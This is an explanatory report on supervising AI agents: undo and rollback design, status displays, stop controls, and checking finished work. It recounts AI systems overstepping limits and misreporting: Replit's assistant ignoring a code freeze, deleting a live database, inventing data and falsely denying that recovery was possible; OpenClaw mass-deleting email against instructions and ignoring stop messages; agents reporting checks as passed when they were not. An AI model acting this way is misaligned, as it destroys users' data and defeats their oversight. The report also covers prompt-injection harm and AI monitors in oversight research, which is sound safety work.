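The best way to keep a message reversible is to delay sending it. Some mail programs hold messages for a short time before sending them, but a ten-minute delay won't help a manager who is away for an hour. If the assistant saves the message as a draft instead, she can review it when she returns.

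In a trial run, the software lists what it would do without doing it. This leaves nothing to undo, but the real run may differ because the data may have changed and a model may not make the same choices twice. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that a fixed program, rather than an assistant, carry out critical steps such as updating a database. The program can also save the original values in an "undo file". The manager's assistant could write such a program, try it on ten pairs, and then run the same program on the rest.

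A staging copy is a separate version of the data that the assistant works on before anything goes live. Users can lose data when they transfer the result. If 12 customers place orders while the assistant is cleaning the copy, those orders will disappear when the manager replaces the live database with that copy. Transferring only the assistant's changes is safer.

Finally, a developer can pair an action with another that undoes it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* shows how to build an assistant that adds documents to a company's knowledge base. The assistant needs approval to save a document. Saving it returns an identifier, which the paired action uses to delete the document if the user changes her mind. Deleting the document doesn't undo the effects on a colleague who has already read it and relied on it.

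### Reversing a run in order

To undo part of a run, the software needs to know what the assistant did, what was there before, and which steps relied on earlier ones. Suppose the assistant merges Anna and Peter Lindqvist as follows:

1. It moves Peter's six past orders to Anna's record.
2. It deletes Peter's record.
3. It adds a $5 voucher to the merged record.
4. It emails Anna about the change.

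To reverse this, the software undoes the steps from last to first. It sends a correction, cancels the voucher if Anna has not spent it, recreates Peter's record, and moves his six orders back. If it began with the orders, there would be no record to move them to. The log must also contain the six order numbers, because Anna's record doesn't show which orders were Peter's.

This method comes from databases, where researchers have used the term "saga" since 1987 for a sequence of steps that each have a compensating action. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies it to assistants. The system saves the inputs, outputs and dependencies of each step, so it can still compensate for the step much later. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), the software retries a failed step if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another way to do it, and rolls back only as a last resort. It uses the log to work out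 which steps depended on which, and undoes the dependent ones first. If an undo action fails, it reports an error. A half-finished reversal can be worse than the original mistake, so the user needs to know where it stopped.

According to AI Engineer, a conference for developers, restarting the work may charge a customer twice if the first payment went through but the software failed to log it. The payment service can prevent this by recognising the repeated request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that an action is safe to retry only if there is evidence that it did not happen the first time, if repeating it has no further effect, or if the receiving system discards duplicates.

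The assistant's memory creates a further problem. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the assistant's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. If the manager restores the database but not the assistant's memory, the assistant may keep working as though the 40 couples were still merged. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore rolls back the facts from the abandoned attempt and keeps only general lessons, such as that a shared email address does not prove two records are duplicates. But if the manager restores the assistant's memory to a point before the emails went out, it may send all 300 again. A system called ACRFence prevents this by keeping a separate log of irreversible effects and checking it after every restoration.

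The user could also see how to undo an action before she allows it. *POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of recovery steps in advance, so that a person can inspect it along with the request. A manager without such software can ask the assistant to write down how to undo each phase. If the answer for the emails is "send an apology", she knows before she approves them that she can't undo them.

### When someone has built on the mistake

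Undoing a step gets harder once other work depends on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files. An AI assistant edited a file, someone else then changed the same file, and the researchers tried three ways of removing the assistant's edit.

| Later change by someone else | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Combine the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
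| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work erased | Stops, later work kept | Assistant's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | Stops, later work kept | Stops, later work kept |

All four files gave the same result in each case. Databases behaved similarly. After the assistant created a table and another user added a row to it, deleting the table erased that row too. The database then looked as it had before the assistant started, so the recovery would have passed a test that only compared the two states.

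A better method for databases is to restore a value only if the current value is still the one the assistant wrote. If the assistant changed Peter's address and Peter has since corrected it himself, the undo does not overwrite his correction. In the tests, this conditional update preserved later changes to the same record and to other records.

These were small tests of cases the researchers had picked, and no two people changed anything at the same time. When several assistants work on the same data, undoing the work of one may require changes to the work of another, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists as an open problem. Some consequences also aren't recorded in any log in the manager's system. For example, if the warehouse has already sent Peter's parcel to the wrong address, somebody has to call the courier.

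There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of the works it classified reported how often recovery succeeded after stored data became corrupted, or how much it cost. No work in the survey from before 2025 had rollback, and only 9.5% of those from 2026 did. Waghmare and Sufi help fill this gap, but they tested recovery procedures they had designed themselves, not an assistant trying to recover from its own mistake.

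### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's assistant and posted about the project daily on X. According to SaaStr, he declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the assistant kept making changes.

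TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* recounts that on 17 July, the eighth day, Lemkin complained that the assistant was hiding faults by inventing data and reports. The next day he wrote that it had deleted his live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the assistant ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty. It could reach the live data because Replit used a single database for testing and live use, which Lemkin had not realised.

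Huang's essay describes about 4,000 fake user records as an attempt to cover up the deletion. But Lemkin was complaining about invented data the day before he reported the deletion, so at least some of it probably had another cause.

When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the assistant falsely told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback could not restore databases. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself, and a Replit spokesperson later told IT Brew that the company's checkpoints had made the recovery possible. SaaStr said the false answer had nearly prevented the recovery.

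Lemkin's company called the answer a lie, with quotation marks around the word, while Replit's spokesperson said the assistant had "hallucinated". Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said it had lacked access to the right internal documents. These distinctions made little difference to Lemkin, who had asked the assistant a question it could not answer reliably. The correct answer, that a rollback included database changes, was already in Replit's public introductory guide, as The Stack pointed out.

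Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit would separate test databases from live ones automatically, improve its rollback system, and add a planning mode in which the assistant could not change anything. Replit also made the assistant search the company's documentation before answering questions about recovery. According to TechSpot, Replit promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze.

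According to Replit's current guide, the assistant cannot modify a live database directly, but its changes can still reach one when a user publishes a new version of an app. Replit then takes any changes the assistant made to the structure of the test database and applies them to the live one. If the assistant has removed a column, publishing could remove the same column from the live data. Users can check for this before publishing in a temporary copy of the live system that Replit offers.

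Separating the databases was the most important of these changes, since it works even if the assistant ignores its instructions. Searching the documentation makes the assistant less likely to give a false answer about recovery, but users shouldn't depend on its answer. Before the run starts, the manager should find out how to restore her database, from the supplier's instructions or by restoring a few records as a test. She should keep the backup in an account that the assistant can't use. If the assistant has her password and the same password protects the backups, one bad command could delete both the data and the copy. She should also make the backup herself, because the AI tools may decide when to take a snapshot, as they do with Replit.

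### Why a small share of actions matters

Most of what assistants do is easier to undo than deleting a live database. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public interface, or about 8,000 in its sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls and may not have known whether a backup existed. Some of the calls were probably tests with no real consequences.

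The 0.8% figure is also per call, but users delegate whole runs. At that rate, a run of 60 calls averages about 0.5 irreversible actions. If these actions were spread randomly, 38% of such runs would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the true share lower.

To see how much of the harm these actions could cause, suppose an assistant takes 1,000 actions, of which eight are irreversible, and 2% of each kind go wrong. A reversible mistake takes 1 minute to undo, and an irreversible one costs 180 minutes of repairs and apologies. The expected losses are:

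- reversible actions: 992 × 0.02 × 1 ≈ 20 minutes
- irreversible actions: 8 × 0.02 × 180 ≈ 29 minutes

So 0.8% of the actions account for about 59% of the expected loss. If reversible and irreversible actions are equally likely to go wrong, the irreversible ones account for more than half of the expected loss whenever an irreversible mistake does over 124 times as much damage as a reversible one. Experience is a poor guide to this risk, because in about 85% of such stretches of 1,000 actions, none of the eight irreversible actions would go wrong, and the user might conclude that she had nothing to worry about.

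The example assumes that the user always notices a reversible mistake in time. Suppose instead that one of the 20 goes unnoticed until the backup has expired, and then also causes a loss of 180 minutes. The expected loss rises from 49 minutes to about 228, and almost four-fifths of it comes from that one late discovery. The manager may therefore gain more by keeping backups longer and checking the merges sooner than by taking more care over the emails.

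### Whether undo makes people careless

A user who knows she can undo everything may stop paying attention. Replit's guide to checkpoints encourages this by telling users they "never have to worry about losing" their work, although a rollback doesn't restore the database unless they ask for that too.

Undo would still save the user time even if it made her somewhat careless. In the example above, a mistake loses her 180 minutes without undo and about 10 on average with it, even counting the one she notices too late. She would have to let through about 18 times as many mistakes before undo left her worse off. The greater danger is that she becomes equally relaxed about actions that undo doesn't cover, and sends 300 emails with the same quick click she uses for a merge in a copy.

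The best reply to the objection is that undo lets her save her attention for the irreversible actions. Checking each of the 992 reversible actions for 10 seconds would take about 165 minutes and would prevent less than half an hour of losses if she caught mistakes as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. If she instead checked each of the eight irreversible actions for two minutes and caught nine mistakes in ten, she would prevent about 26 minutes of losses with 16 minutes of work.

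Whether undo reduces approval prompts depends on the work. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs. Asking before every change would have produced 1,895 prompts. Their own rule, which accounts for reversibility and what the assistant has already read, would have produced 1,904. Saving a copy before changing a file removed just one prompt, because only one change met their conditions for exact restoration from a copy.

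Asking only about high-severity actions took 1,087 prompts, 43% fewer than asking about every change, but it was less safe. In 29 other runs, hidden instructions misled the assistant and the researchers could identify the harmful action. Asking only about high-severity actions would have covered 9 of those harmful actions, asking about every change would have covered 18, and Waghmare and Sufi's rule would have covered all 29. Their rule covered the extra 11 only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

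Nobody answered any prompts in this study, so it can't show whether undo makes people careless. It does suggest that an undo feature saves few approvals if the assistant mostly works on systems where the feature can't restore the previous state. This is another reason for the manager to have the merges done in a copy of the database, where she can discard a bad result.

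## Following a run and stopping it

Backups let the manager repair the database after a mistake, but she will have less to repair if she notices the bad matching rule while the assistant is still working. During the 40-minute run, she will look at her phone once or twice over lunch, for perhaps ten seconds each time. Whether that helps depends on what the screen shows and what she can do from it.

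### What a returning user needs to see

Many assistants show their work as a long conversation or a list of actions, so someone who has been away has to read back through it to find out where things stand. She needs five pieces of information instead: the current goal, the progress so far, the assumptions the assistant has made, the next action with serious consequences, and any question that is waiting for her. Partway through the database project, a useful display might look like this:

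| Item | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Current goal | One record per customer, addresses in the courier's format, and an email to everyone whose record changes |
| Progress | 110 of 160 merges finished, addresses not started |
| Assumptions | Records with the same email address belong to one customer. In 40 of these pairs, the first names differ. |
| Next consequential action | Send 300 emails in about 15 minutes |
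| Waiting for an answer | Nothing |

The progress line would only reassure her, since the run is on schedule and has produced no errors. She can see the mistake in the line about assumptions, and the line below it shows how long she has to act. The figures should come from the database and the mail service wherever possible, because the assistant's account of its work may be wrong.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for people whose main attention is on other work. It builds on calm technology, a 1990s idea that devices should stay at the edge of a person's attention and move to the centre only when needed. In this design, the software keeps a lasting record of each task, separate from the conversation, that covers the goal, the constraints, the current state, the actions available to the user, and the history.

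A user can delegate (state or revise the goal in words), adjust (use a control, such as a pause button) or check (read the current state without giving an instruction). Routine controls keep their place and meaning between visits, so the user doesn't have to write a message or learn a new screen each time. If the software can't determine the task's state, the display should show that the state is unknown.

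The desktop prototype Orvlet shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with its status and one main button. The label fades after three seconds without activity, and pointing at it opens a card with more detail. If the assistant needs an answer, the question appears at the edge of the screen without taking over the keyboard, and stays until the user reads or dismisses it.

Jin and colleagues report no test with users, so it is unknown whether people notice problems sooner or understand a task better with this design. Their examples are also simple: background music, clocks and a countdown, a count of a software project's followers, and a comparison of two share prices. None involves a long series of dependent steps or an action that is hard to undo.

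The record has no separate place for assumptions or for the assistant's next consequential action, which were the two most useful lines in the manager's display. Leaving them out hardly matters for background music, but it matters more for tasks with larger consequences. A fading label is also a poor way to notify someone about 300 emails. Jin and colleagues leave open how prominently an assistant should ask for attention, particularly when several tasks need it at once.

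### Four ways to step in

A user who checks on a run may want to ask about it, redirect it, pause it or end it. Products sometimes offer one message box for all four, although the software must handle each request differently.

| Intervention | What the user wants | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for status | To know what is happening without changing it | An up-to-date record that she can read while the assistant is busy |
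| Redirecting | To keep the good work and change the rest | A message that arrives before the next action, and an assistant that also corrects earlier work based on the old instruction |
| Pausing | Time to think or investigate | Software that holds every further action, leaves the data in a usable state, and saves enough to continue |
| Ending the run | No further actions | A control that works without the assistant's cooperation, and a list of everything it has started |

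Reading the status from a record is safer than asking the assistant for it. The assistant may not answer until it has finished its current action, and its answer may be false, as Lemkin found when he asked Replit's assistant about recovering his data.

Pausing is harder than it looks because stopping at the wrong moment can leave misleading records. If the software halts after the assistant has moved Peter Lindqvist's six orders to his wife's record but before it has deleted his own, the staff will see a customer who appears never to have bought anything. Good software completes or reverses the current merge before it pauses. Customers may also place orders or correct their addresses during a two-hour pause, in which case the assistant has to read those records again before it continues.

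When the manager suspects a serious fault, she should pause the run before asking for an explanation. The harm done after she notices is roughly the rate at which the assistant causes it times how long she takes to stop it. If the mail service sends two emails a second, it will send all 300 in two and a half minutes. If she waits two minutes for an explanation, she can stop only the last 60. If the pause turns out to be needless, it will have delayed the run by a few minutes.

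### Why people interrupt

Most interruptions are less dramatic than this. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by apparent cause. Users most often wanted to supply missing technical context or correct something (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed their requirements.

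These categories cover only 68% of the interruptions, and Claude inferred the reasons from the sessions, so the exact figures are uncertain. They still suggest that redirecting is the intervention users need most. Changes of mind were fairly rare, and in about a third of cases the user knew something that the assistant didn't know or had got wrong. The assistant might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking earlier.

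The second-largest group points to a weakness in status displays. A user who sees no activity for five minutes can't tell whether the assistant is working on something difficult or has stalled. If the display showed when the assistant last completed an action and what it was waiting for, she could interrupt a stalled run and leave a working one alone.

### Changing the request during a run

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well assistants respond to a changed request. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a code-sharing site, an online shop, a system for managing a shop, and a map. Each task has a result that software can check.

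Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as a flawed opening request and a later message that put it right, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The message could do one of three things:

- An addition supplied a detail that was missing.
- A revision corrected a mistake, such as a wrong date or product.
- A retraction withdrew a restriction that the user no longer wanted.

The researchers first let the assistant complete the flawed request and counted its actions. They then replayed the same run up to a set point, normally 60% of the way through, inserted the message, and let the assistant continue. They judged the result against the corrected request.

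The table gives the success rates for the six models, calculated from the published counts of successful and failed runs. The first figure in each cell is for runs that never received the message, and the second is for runs that did. (The appendix describes two of the outcome labels the wrong way round, so these figures follow the main text.)

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
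| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Every model made some use of the message, and most of the successes came within about ten actions of it. But even the best model failed nearly half the time. No run had the correct request from the start, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the interruption caused those failures. Some of the tasks may have been too hard for these models anyway.

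Tasks that a model completed without the message but failed with it are better evidence of harm. With additions, each model had only one to five such failures. With retractions, Mistral failed 10 of the 21 tasks it had completed without the message, and Opus failed 6 of 50. Chance probably explains some of these failures, since a model rarely does a task exactly the same way twice.

The researchers also tried tasks that needed three messages of mixed types. Opus succeeded in 21% of them after one message, 36% after two and 42% after all three. DeepSeek's success rate fell after the third message. Zou and colleagues interpret this as new information interfering with old, but the fall amounts to one task out of 165.

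Additions barely changed the number of actions. The average change ranged from about one fewer action for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. The models wrote more text, measured in tokens (short pieces of words), with increases of 8% for Opus and 44% for Haiku. More than 90% of Haiku's extra text came from tasks it failed both with and without the message.

Retractions reduced the average number of actions for all six models, and revisions did so for four. Changing the request may not save work, though, because the count probably leaves out the actions before the message. Successful Opus runs averaged 7.2 actions after a revision, but uninterrupted runs averaged 16 and the message came 60% of the way through, or about 10 actions in.

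An assistant can accept a correction without applying it. In one example, an assistant was comparing walking and driving times to a university and had already entered a starting point on the map when the user told it to start from Randyland, a different place in the same city. In the failed run, the assistant left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the map recalculate both times before it answered.

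The manager could have the same problem if she told the assistant to match records by full name and postal address from now on. The assistant might apply the new rule only to the remaining records and leave the 40 couples merged. She should say which earlier work the change affects and ask for a list of corrected records before the assistant continues.

InterruptBench does not test stopping or pausing. It delivers every message to the model, so its results don't show whether a message would get through in a real product. Zou and colleagues also designed the messages to add information without invalidating earlier progress, so the results are a weak guide to how a model would handle a correction that requires undoing 40 merges. All six models tested date from 2025, and no real users took part.

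### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of the assistant OpenClaw while it was deleting her email. She is the Meta researcher in Huang's example of a forgotten instruction.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the arrangement had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then gave OpenClaw access to her real inbox. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

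Yue's real inbox was much larger than the test one. She said its size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working, and that the assistant lost her original instruction as a result. No independent investigation has confirmed her explanation.

OpenClaw began to run commands that removed messages in bulk. The screenshot she posted shows one command labelled the "nuclear option", with a note about trashing everything in the inbox from before 15 February except messages on a list to keep. Another note describes looping until everything old was gone.

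Yue was following on her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked the assistant what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The assistant kept running commands. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reportedly stopped the assistant there.

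Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the director lost hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them. The commands refer to trashing messages, so she may have been able to restore some. She called the incident a rookie mistake, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*.

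### Why a stop message can fail

OpenClaw has stop commands that work through chat. If a message exactly matches a phrase on a list, the software aborts the run without leaving the decision to the model. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was one of these phrases. She had written longer messages, as people do when they are alarmed.

Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and accepted punctuation after a stop phrase. This implies that at least two of her messages had not counted as stop commands before. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three stop phrases she tried. But a list can't cover everything a frightened user might type, and this one omits "stop deleting my emails".

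OpenClaw treats a message that doesn't match the list as an ordinary instruction and handles it according to a setting. By default, it now passes the message along the next time it calls the model, so a command that is already running may finish first. Two other settings hold messages until the current run ends, by which time the inbox could be empty. A fourth aborts the run and starts again with the new message. Yue did not say which setting applied to her.

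A message telling the model to stop works only if the model receives it in time, interprets it as an order to stop, and gives it priority over the task. Ending the process doesn't depend on any of this, because the operating system shuts down the program whatever the model was about to do.

This works only if she has access to the computer. If the assistant runs on the provider's servers, she has no Mac mini to reach and depends on the provider's stop control. Closing a window may not stop the task, since many assistants are meant to continue in the background. In Orvlet, for instance, the task keeps running after the display is collapsed.

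If the manager gave the assistant its own login, she can also disable that login from her phone, and the database will then reject any further commands the assistant sends. This may not take effect at once if the system lets existing connections continue. Both methods are worth testing on a harmless job, such as listing files, before a run that matters.

### What can remain after a stop

The most obvious thing a stopped run can leave behind is a half-finished change. If the assistant has merged the records of 17 of the 40 couples, the database contains records made under two different rules, and restarting from the beginning could process some of them twice. The manager needs to know which action finished last and whether another was under way.

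Programs that the assistant launched may also still be running. OpenClaw lists a separate command for ending background processes, but the user has to ask the assistant to run it, which is awkward if she no longer trusts the assistant. She can end a process through the operating system instead, but only if she knows which one to look for.

An assistant may also have handed parts of the job to other assistants. According to OpenClaw's *Agent coordination*, these helpers run in their own sessions as background tasks, and the user has commands to list them, redirect them, and end one or all of them. If the manager stops a run while one helper is correcting addresses and another is drafting emails, the manager should check that both have stopped.

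Queued and scheduled jobs can still run after everything else has stopped. The manager has to cancel any emails still in the mail service's queue. Willison (2026) noted in February that if Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, was closed when a scheduled task came due, it would run the task automatically when the user reopened the app. Someone who closed the app to prevent a task could therefore start it by reopening the app.

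Software designed to survive crashes creates a similar risk. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) describe a version that resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This is helpful after a power cut, but a user who switched off the computer to end a run should check that the run has not resumed.

The manager should first deal with anything that can still act, namely the mail queue, background programs, other assistants and scheduled jobs. She should then inspect the data and decide what to undo. If she inspects the data first, the records may change while she is reading them.

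### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

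The interruption must stop the system in a safe state. A control that stopped a merge halfway and left the customer records unusable would arguably not meet that standard.

The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly because of its use. It covers listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, with some exceptions. It also covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU safety rules, such as those for lifts and toys. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

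Many everyday assistants fall outside Article 14. An assistant doesn't become high-risk merely because it works for hours, has access to someone's email or can delete a database. The assistants handling Yue's inbox and the manager's customer records would not normally qualify as high-risk, although one that ranked job applicants for the same firm probably would. Article 14 therefore doesn't require the supplier to provide a stop button for most office work, so the manager should check whether hers works before she leaves the assistant unattended.

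## Checking the finished work

If the manager doesn't stop the run, it ends with a message that the job is done. The customer records look tidy, 300 emails are waiting as drafts, and a short summary lists what the assistant did. She now has to decide whether to accept the work. This is hard because the assistant's most important decision may not appear in the records, the drafts or the summary.

### What the result and the trace leave out

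A wrong result can be harder to spot than an unfinished one because it can look complete. For example, if an assistant mistakenly combines a husband and wife into one customer record, that record looks like any other.

The trace contains more, but few people read all of it. In the main test of Atlas, review software built by Suh and colleagues, the 28 runs lasted 84 minutes on average and each produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Of the 14 researchers who took part, 13 said they normally skim a run's output and concentrate on what looks important, and only two read it from beginning to end.

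A final report can present results in full without mentioning a choice in the code that undermined them. Suh and colleagues interviewed one researcher who discovered by accident that the assistant had capped a sample at 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that a single wrong condition in a program had invalidated a whole experiment, and noticed only because they had the expertise to find the result suspicious.

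### Three studies of people checking results

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft assistant that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over or try again. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the assistant could not find the youth price and estimated it, which was the most common fault. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The assistant also assumed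 that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the assistant raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

Adding a pizza to an online shopping cart went wrong in only one of nine attempts. In that attempt, the log listed three items and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained two.

In the second study, participants judged whether finished results were correct, using three kinds of summary that the researchers prepared by hand. A flowchart showed the steps, a cited text explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

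| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong results | Correct judgements of right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but its lead over the flowchart on wrong results was only six judgements. People also saw each summary with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap. They spent longest on the specification and went back to the full trace more often with it, which may also have helped.

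The third study tested a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the results were wrong. When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one.

The researchers express such differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The spread here was about 62 seconds, so saving 41 seconds gives a *g* of −0.65.

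Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18), or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display. The gain came from right results, all of which people accepted with the new display. But people who missed an error were more confident in their answer with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6 (*g* = 0.85).

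These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be a large saving or none. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the effect could be anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for the rise in confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero, and the estimate is based on 11 missed errors with each display. Many participants also redid the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. The more dependable finding is that people in all three studies missed many errors while they had the assistant's record in front of them.

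### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong result by saying the assistant's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* made a similar mistake before the work began, trusting plausible plans whether or not the plans were correct.

In the aquarium task, for example, the assistant looks up the ticket prices, multiplies them by four visits, and compares the total with the cost of the passes. The method is reasonable, but one of the prices is wrong, and the description of the steps is the same whether that price is real or estimated.

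A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result. Suppose 70% of an assistant's results are right, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs that produce a right result and 80% of those that produce a wrong one. A user who sees a reasonable process should raise her estimate that the result is right from 70% to only 73%. Suppose she instead looks up one ticket price from the result herself, a check that 95% of right results and 20% of wrong ones would pass. If the result passes, her estimate should rise from 70% to 92%.

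People also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Sometimes they accepted an answer because it came with evidence, even though the evidence did not support it.

A list of requirements and assumptions shows the user where a sensible process can go wrong. She can check a requirement such as "uses the aquarium's published youth price" against the result without retracing the whole run. An assumption such as "the family does not live in Washington" shows her a choice she might disagree with, and often only she knows the right answer. The list can also show what the assistant failed to find. One participant ranked it first for this reason, since the other two summaries had seemed confident with little basis.

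However, the ticks beside the requirements can mislead users. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked a requirement as met whenever the assistant reported in its trace that it was, even if the report was false. They suspect that the prominent green ticks contributed to the false confidence in the third study. Users should still check each requirement, because a tick shows only what the assistant reported.

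### Changes that pass every test

Another possibility is to have a second AI model look for the choices that a user should verify. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well models do this in programming. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three tests with 100 examples each:

- SpecGAP removes a few requirements from a project's documentation. The model has to find behaviour in the program that the documentation no longer specifies.
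- SilentSwap makes five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but pass all its existing tests. The model has to find them.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the assistant had done. The model sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision that the user should have been asked to confirm.

In one example of a silent change, a program that should grade answers by exact match instead accepts any answer with a similar meaning. It runs normally, produces a score and passes the existing tests, but the score no longer measures the same thing. To confirm that each change was real, the researchers wrote an extra test that the original program passed and the altered one failed.

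The manager's project could go wrong in the same way, because the assistant could merge the wrong people's records and still match the record count in her brief.

The tests covered eight models. For three of them, Sun and colleagues counted the items that each model failed to identify fully, and the table shows the share it identified fully. The models had help from a method that groups related evidence and links it to its source.

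| What the model had to find | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour missing from the documentation | 25% | 47% | 44% |
| The location of a silent change | 56% | 72% | 78% |
| The decision a user later objected to | 41% | 43% | 45% |

An AI judge scored these answers. A second judge scored the real sessions more strictly, giving all three models 34% or 35%. On a looser measure that required only one correct piece of evidence, the best of the eight models succeeded in 61% of the real sessions with the method and 55% without it.

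The tests were easier than real checking in one respect, because the models were told that each altered program contained five changes and that each session contained one important decision. But the models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, and higher settings or newer models would probably do better.

The model had the relevant evidence in 69% to 81% of the failures in the two tests on programs, and in every failure in the real sessions. Like the people in the Microsoft studies, the models often failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence they had.

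False alarms are a problem too. In a separate test, half of the sessions contained a decision worth raising and half did not. Without the method, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its alarms were almost useless for telling them apart. With the method, GLM-5.3 raised an alarm in 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. An alarm from a reviewer like GLM-5.3 with the method is worth following up, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the work is sound.

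Sun and colleagues also gave Codex five tasks based on documented problems, once with a review procedure that made it inspect the underlying records and once without. In one task, Codex without the procedure reported that a connection to an outside service had passed all four checks, but the software had reused a stored reply and never contacted the service. With the procedure, Codex found this and stated that the live connection remained unverified. This illustrates how a check can pass without testing what the user cares about, though a single pair of runs can't show how often the procedure helps.

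### Showing the options that the assistant rejected

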